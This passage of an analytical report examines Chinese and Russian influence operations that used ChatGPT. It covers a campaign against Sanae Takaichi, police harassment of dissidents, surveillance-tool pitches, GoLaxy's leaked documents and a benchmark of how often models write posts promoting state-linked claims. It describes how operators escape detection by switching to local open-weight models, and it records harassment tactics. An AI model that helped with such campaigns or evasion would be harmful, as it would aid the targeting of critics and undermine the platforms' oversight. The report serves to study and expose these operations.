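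AI seems to have played an even smaller part in the public work of Dark Clark, the Latin American operation that OpenAI placed in Category 5. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny. They also used it to create fake leaked documents. But *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that much of the material published by their front organisation, the Social Research Center, appeared to be original research by local staff who did not know they were working for Russians. Part of the evidence for the operation's success comes from the operators' own claims, and they had an incentive to exaggerate to their superior.

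A third Russian operation built an elaborate front but had limited reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that used ChatGPT mainly to promote its website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3. Most of its social media posts had few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

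None of the Chinese cases in the table involved local researchers like Dark Clark's. Sponsored Discontent comes closest to No Bell, since both placed articles in real news outlets. These cases suggest that Chinese operators would gain more reach from further deals with publishers than from a better language model. That could change if AI became good at interpersonal tasks, such as persuading an editor to run an article or winning a local researcher's trust.

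### Data centres and OpenAI's interests

OpenAI has a commercial reason to find that ChatGPT gave propagandists little help, and it also has a reason to show that it catches them. These interests bear only indirectly on most of its reports, but its June 2026 report covers a political dispute in which the company has a direct stake.

The Data Center Bandwagon operators posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, which set what power plants earn for being available when demand is high. Fake accounts then posted the comic strips on X with links to real news stories. OpenAI needs data centres to train and run its models, and the report calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership".

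Readers could come to associate ordinary opponents of data centres with Beijing. People can worry about their electricity bills without being influenced by China, and a Chinese operator's interest in a complaint doesn't make it false. OpenAI partly guarded against this association by calling the debate legitimate, acknowledging that the operators were exploiting existing concerns, and writing that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. But it also described the campaign as significant because it showed Chinese operators testing narratives against American AI infrastructure. That may be a fair reading of the operators' intentions, but it doesn't show that they played any part in the public opposition.

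OpenAI was a target in the other June 2026 case. Accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, which the company said was entirely false. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI could not link them to the banned users in its usual way and relied on their behaviour on X instead. They repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Every account that quoted the post seemed inauthentic, and X appears to have suspended them all independently of OpenAI's assessment. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, but weaker than a match between a prompt and a post.

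An earlier campaign makes it plausible that Chinese operators would attack OpenAI. In 2022, Spamouflage attacked Lynas, an Australian rare earths company, over a planned processing plant in Texas, and it later targeted two North American competitors. ASPI and Mandiant both judged that the aim was to hurt rivals of China's rare earths industry. But OpenAI didn't publish post or view counts for either June 2026 campaign, so outsiders can't compare the data centre posts with the much larger American argument about electricity prices.

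## What the operators' own documents reveal

An operation's plans, status reports and sales pitches can show what the operators wanted and how they judged their own work, although people who write such documents often want to impress a superior or a client. OpenAI saw Sneer Review's performance review and, later, the June 2026 work reports, but the fullest set of internal documents came from a single ChatGPT account. In February 2026, OpenAI linked this account to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user called the work "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

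### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was days away from becoming Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. Under the plan, operators would spread negative comments about her, attack her stance on immigration, stir up complaints about the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and direct anger at American tariffs. They would also post positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia. For the immigration theme, the user suggested emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from fake accounts in the names of foreign residents.

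ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report still included the five attacks but no longer mentioned Inner Mongolia. The user now claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, starting in late October. In November, accounts posted the same memes under a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. One YouTube channel used both versions on the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their own Japanese.

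Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the operation. By 28 November, none of the channel's versions of the video had more than four views. The operation's most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108, and its posts on X typically had no engagement. But these figures cover only what was still online. By the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days, and nobody has published view counts for those.

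OpenAI's written report says the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT after the refusal. Axios, citing OpenAI, reported that the operators had likely used Chinese models on their own machines, but the written report doesn't mention those models. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably had another tool. It is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT's help would have made the campaign any better.

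### What OpenAI could check

The Takaichi campaign was one of many that the user described. OpenAI summarised the status reports but did not publish them, and it did not explain how it had linked the user to law enforcement. It did compare many of the user's claims with public evidence.

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| The operation launched a hashtag against Takaichi | The hashtag, with matching memes, on several platforms |
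| Operators built a website with personal information about more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same unusual name, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024 |
| Operators spread false news that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A 2023 news report about the rumour, and an X account that posted an obituary at the time |
| Operators impersonated dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts in the name of the dissident Hui Bo, all created on the same day |
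| False complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo's account | A restricted account, but no proof that anyone had sent the complaints |
| One province had 300 operators, and other provinces had similar teams | No way to confirm it |
| Teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and other AI models | No way to confirm it |

The hashtag is the best evidence that the user had inside knowledge. Someone could have learned about the website or the death rumour from news reports, but the hashtag was new and obscure, and the user wrote about it within days of when it first appeared. The user had also asked for help with the plan before the campaign began.

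This doesn't verify the numbers, because an official who is truthful about a hashtag could still inflate the size of a department. The user also claimed thousands of accounts, activity on more than 300 foreign platforms, tens of thousands of posts on them, and millions of posts on Chinese networks. Only the platforms could check most of these claims, and none of them can check the department's headcount.

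### Fewer than 150 posts in 50,000

According to one update, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

The figure is informative because operators usually have a reason to make their results look good. The unit may also have recorded posts that platforms deleted before OpenAI could look for them. The user may have been boasting about the 150 successes or using the low figure to argue for more staff. In either case, popular posts appear to have been rare by the unit's own count, which supports what OpenAI found from outside.

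The user's figure counts a post with 299 comments the same as a post that nobody saw. It also doesn't separate real people from the operation's own accounts, so the authentic share could be far below 0.3%. If the number of successful posts was close to 150, though, those posts had at least roughly 45,000 shares or comments in total, and perhaps far more. That would mean a real audience if the accounts belonged to real people.

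The 0.3% figure also has no baseline. Most posts by ordinary people never get 300 shares either, so 0.3% may be a poor result for a large government operation but normal for social media. OpenAI did not date the 50,000 posts or say how many the unit had made with AI, so the figure can't show whether AI raised or lowered engagement.

### Harm without a large audience

Much of the work described in the status reports was meant to silence individual critics, which doesn't require a large audience. The user mentioned over 100 tactics, including insulting dissidents, impersonating them, spreading rumours about them and reporting them to platforms for invented violations. Some of the pressure was offline. The user said that officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, and that plain-clothes officers had put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives.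 In another case, operators had supposedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements were illegal.

According to the user, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI couldn't confirm this but wrote that the claims "should not be taken lightly". Three of the targeted X accounts it checked, including Hui Bo's, were still active at the end of November 2025. That is some evidence against the user's more dramatic claims, but critics who gave up early may never have been well known enough for investigators to check.

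The general pattern has support from outside OpenAI. In 2023, the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents in the United States and elsewhere, and of hacking into livestreams. To measure the effects, which view counts don't show, researchers would need to ask the targets whether they now post less and whether anyone has contacted their families. X could also check its records to see whether false complaints caused the restriction on Hui Bo's account.

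### Pitches for monitoring tools

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts, likely from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool that would monitor posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. The tool was supposed to look for calls to attend protests about human rights in China and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. The operators also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

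The same group also wrote comments about Chinese dissident organisations and American politics, but OpenAI couldn't find any of these online.

OpenAI reported two similar cases in October 2025. One user asked ChatGPT for promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another user, likely connected to a government entity, asked for help proposing a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself.

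In all three cases, OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the tools. A sales pitch is good evidence of what the seller thinks the government wants to buy, but it doesn't reliably show that the product works. OpenAI also wrote that the October activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than an institution adopting it, and called its findings "a limited snapshot".

### What the companies can't see

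The code for the Peer Review tool shows why OpenAI sees only part of these operations. The model it listed most often for the analysis was Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI saw the code only because someone asked ChatGPT to fix it, and it learned about the Takaichi campaign because an operator wanted help wording a report. An operator who used only local models would not appear in OpenAI's records.

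Bans can also push operators out of view. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had seen users move to open-source models after its safeguards or enforcement caused too much friction. A company's list of cases is also weak evidence of which countries are most active. Anthropic's nine influence cases in September 2026 came from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions, according to the radio station WDBO, which did not mention China. But Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) reported that the same report's surveillance cases did include China. Chinese propagandists may rarely use Claude, or Anthropic may have missed them or chosen other examples.

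*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 17 models, gives some idea of how much help these operators could get elsewhere. The researchers collected claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, kept those that would do the most harm if believed, and asked the models to write social media posts promoting them. A model "complied" if its answer repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. The researchers also tested harmless political facts and well-documented criticisms of China. The table shows how often eight of the models complied.

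| Model | Developer | State-linked claims | Harmless facts | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 67% | 96% | 18% |
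| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B | Mistral (France) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

An operator whom one company turns away can therefore easily find a model that refuses less often, and it need not be Chinese. The two DeepSeek models promoted most of the state-linked claims but often refused to write posts based on true criticisms of China. Those refusals are unlikely to hinder someone who writes propaganda for Beijing.

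The benchmark also helps explain why ChatGPT refused to plan the Takaichi campaign even though other operators had used it to write propaganda posts. The Takaichi user openly asked for a plan to discredit a politician, whereas the benchmark's prompts never mentioned propaganda or where a claim came from. The plainest request, to write a post, had the highest compliance rate. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, although it toned down the claim in about a third of its answers.

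Quelle and colleagues tested only English prompts and did not include Qwen, one of the models the Takaichi user named. They measured whether a model would write a post but did not test whether anyone would believe it.

### GoLaxy's leaked documents

Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese data company, provide information that doesn't depend on any AI company's records. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University, revealed them in August 2025. The documents total 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the source appeared to be an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions.

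In the documents, GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that follows public debates, builds profiles of individual users and produces messages aimed at them. The company claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. It identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts during the dispute over Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. In December 2023, it recommended messages that could exploit divisions in Taiwan before the election.

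Goldstein and Benson wrote that AI-driven propaganda of this kind was already "operational". The evidence that GoLaxy wanted to sell it is stronger than the evidence that it was operational. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically, or how well its campaigns had worked. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they reveal little about what the company can do with current models. GoLaxy says on its website that it now uses DeepSeek.

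The newspaper described one apparent failure. GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's pandemic policies, but public opposition later forced the government to abandon them. That reversal is a poor test of the campaign because China blocks Facebook, so most protesters would never have seen the posts.

GoLaxy denied that it was building a bot network or had done any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and called The New York Times's information about it "misinformation". It also said that it had no affiliation with any government organisation. This seems to contradict its own website, which said that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, had founded it. GoLaxy began removing references to its national security work from the site after the newspaper contacted it.

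### Police, contractors and the armed forces

The clearest links in these cases are to the police and to private companies, such as the technology company that probably ran Data Center Bandwagon. The Tech and Tariffs users wrote in terms typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them. The police link in the Takaichi case fits Meta's earlier attribution of Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

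The Chinese government rejects the allegations. On 26 February 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was unfamiliar with the matter and did "not see any basis for this accusation", The Edge Singapore reported. The next day she called the claims groundless, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026).

OpenAI has not attributed the Takaichi campaign, or any of the eight cases it published between 2024 and June 2026, to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The closest link to the PLA is GoLaxy, a company that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions, according to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026). But this claim does not show that the PLA ordered a particular campaign, and Defense One (2025) noted that there was no public confirmation of direct government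 control over GoLaxy.

The PLA has a doctrine of "cognitive domain operations", which involves shaping how an adversary's leaders, soldiers and public see events and make decisions, in peacetime as well as in war. Some campaigns in the threat reports would fit that description, but police officers and contractors can use the same methods without military involvement. The lack of a PLA case is not good evidence that the PLA stays out of such work, because a military unit that ran its own models would leave no trace in ChatGPT's records.
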